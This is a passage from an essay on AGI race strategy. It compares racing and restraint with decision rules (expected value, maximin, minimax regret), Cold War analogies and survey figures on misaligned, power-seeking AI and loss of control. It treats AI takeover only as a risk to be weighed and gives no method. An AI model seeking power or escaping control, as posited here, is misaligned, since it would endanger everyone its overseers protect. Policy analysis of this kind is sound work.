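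One reply is that a country can race to avoid coming second, without planning to dominate. If the United States has AGI a year before China, China never gets a year in which it alone has AGI. But if a year isn't long enough for the United States to gain a decisive advantage, it probably isn't long enough for China either. The reply is strongest if a one-year lead is decisive and Beijing would use it more ruthlessly than Washington would. That position is coherent, and Gwern's question is partly about willingness to use a lead. But anyone who holds it has to accept that the United States will decline to use its advantage and China will catch up, unless the two governments reach an agreement first.

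### If misalignment is unlikely

Someone who thinks misalignment is very unlikely has a simpler reply to all these arguments: if the total risk is low enough, racing is the better choice even if it causes all of that risk. In the worked example the limit is 8.1%, because restraint with no risk would be worth only 0.85. Most of the survey medians given earlier are below that limit.

Rendall and colleagues object to dismissing the danger just because superintelligence is hard to imagine. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, and biological warfare is now a real threat. They also report that 40% of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Since the survey's median estimates of the chance of catastrophe were low, many researchers seem to expect people to contain such systems.

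An estimate can also be low because its author is confident in one view of alignment, and a little doubt about that view can raise the estimate a lot. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the risk from racing is 1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%. Her average is 5.9%, and she should still race. If she raises the 10% to 20%, her average becomes 10.8%, and she should prefer restraint, provided it would remove nearly all of the risk.

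The 8.1% limit also falls when the comparison includes other dangers, dropping to about 0.5% with the earlier guesses about dictatorship at home. Someone who thinks alignment is easy should take those guesses particularly seriously, since a coup would need an AGI that reliably obeys its owners. She may believe that American institutions would hold, but she then needs to defend that belief as well as her low estimate of misalignment.

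### Choosing without knowing the odds

Nobody can measure most of the probabilities in these calculations. Governments had a similar problem in the Cold War, when some people adopted the slogan "Better dead than Red". According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, the slogan implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" of AI if falling behind seemed intolerable. They compare several powers doing this at once to Russian roulette. If five powers each took an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 41%.

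An official can reject the slogan, which puts v below 0, and still act much like someone who believes it. In a forced choice with no other danger, anyone whose v is below 0.9 should accept a 10% risk to prevent a rival victory.

The physicist Arthur Compton took nearly the opposite view when scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying it would be "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. He would still accept some risk, and *Superintelligence Strategy* gives his threshold as three in a million. If the bomb had been the only way to prevent a certain Nazi victory, that threshold would have implied a v of 0.999997. If the bomb had reduced the chance of a Nazi victory by only 10 percentage points, the implied v would have been 0.99997. Hardly anybody who recommends racing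 or restraint today has a v that high, but Compton may have expected Nazi rule to end some day, and nobody can count on that after a victory won with AGI.

McMahan (1986) objected that the old "red or dead" debate oversimplified the issue, because no actual policy offered a choice between certain Soviet domination and certain nuclear war. Keeping a nuclear deterrent carried some risk of war, while giving it up carried a greater risk of domination. A 1980 utilitarian defence of deterrence described this as a choice between a smaller risk of a graver disaster and a greater risk of a lesser one. It argued that neither of the two standard decision rules could plausibly settle such a choice, proposed another principle, and concluded that a utilitarian could accept deterrence.

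The choice between racing and restraint resembles the one about deterrence, except that deterrence succeeds if nobody ever uses the weapons, whereas a successful race ends with somebody running an AGI. The standard decision rules have much the same trouble with both. Maximising expected value, as in the calculations above, requires numbers that people may have to make up. Another rule, maximin, is to choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It can't settle this choice, because a misaligned catastrophe is possible under either policy. A stricter version would first minimise the *chance* of the worst outcome. Few people would accept that version, because anyone who thinks misalignment is the graver disaster would always have to choose the policy with the lower misalignment risk, even if the difference were one in a billion and the policy guaranteed rule by the rival.

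A less extreme rule is to choose the policy with the lowest total chance of either disaster. It requires only a judgment about which total is larger. In the worked example, restraint carries a 5% risk of misaligned catastrophe and a 28.5% chance of rival victory, for a total of 33.5%. Racing carries 25% and 11.25%, for a total of about 36%. The rule therefore narrowly favors restraint, but it would favor racing if racing's misalignment risk were below 21.8%. The rule gives the same answers as a calculation with v set at 0, because it treats the two disasters as equally bad. It suits someone who thinks they are about equally bad, but it makes racing look too attractive for someone whose v is 0.5.

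People who can give ranges, but no probabilities within them, can compare regrets instead. The regret of a policy is how much worse it turns out than the alternative would have been. The rule is to choose the policy with the smaller maximum regret. Suppose the risk under racing could be anything from 8% to 25% and v anything from 0 to 0.8, with the other figures in the example unchanged. The largest regret from racing is then 0.17, which occurs when the risk is high and a rival victory would have been tolerable. The rule therefore favours restraint, whose largest regret is 0.12, which occurs when the risk is low and a rival victory is as bad as extinction.

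If v could be as low as −1, the largest regret from restraint rises to 0.26 and the rule favours racing. A person who uses the rule has to decide whether to consider a regime that much worse than extinction. She doesn't have to estimate its probability, so if she considers it, it counts in full however unlikely it is.
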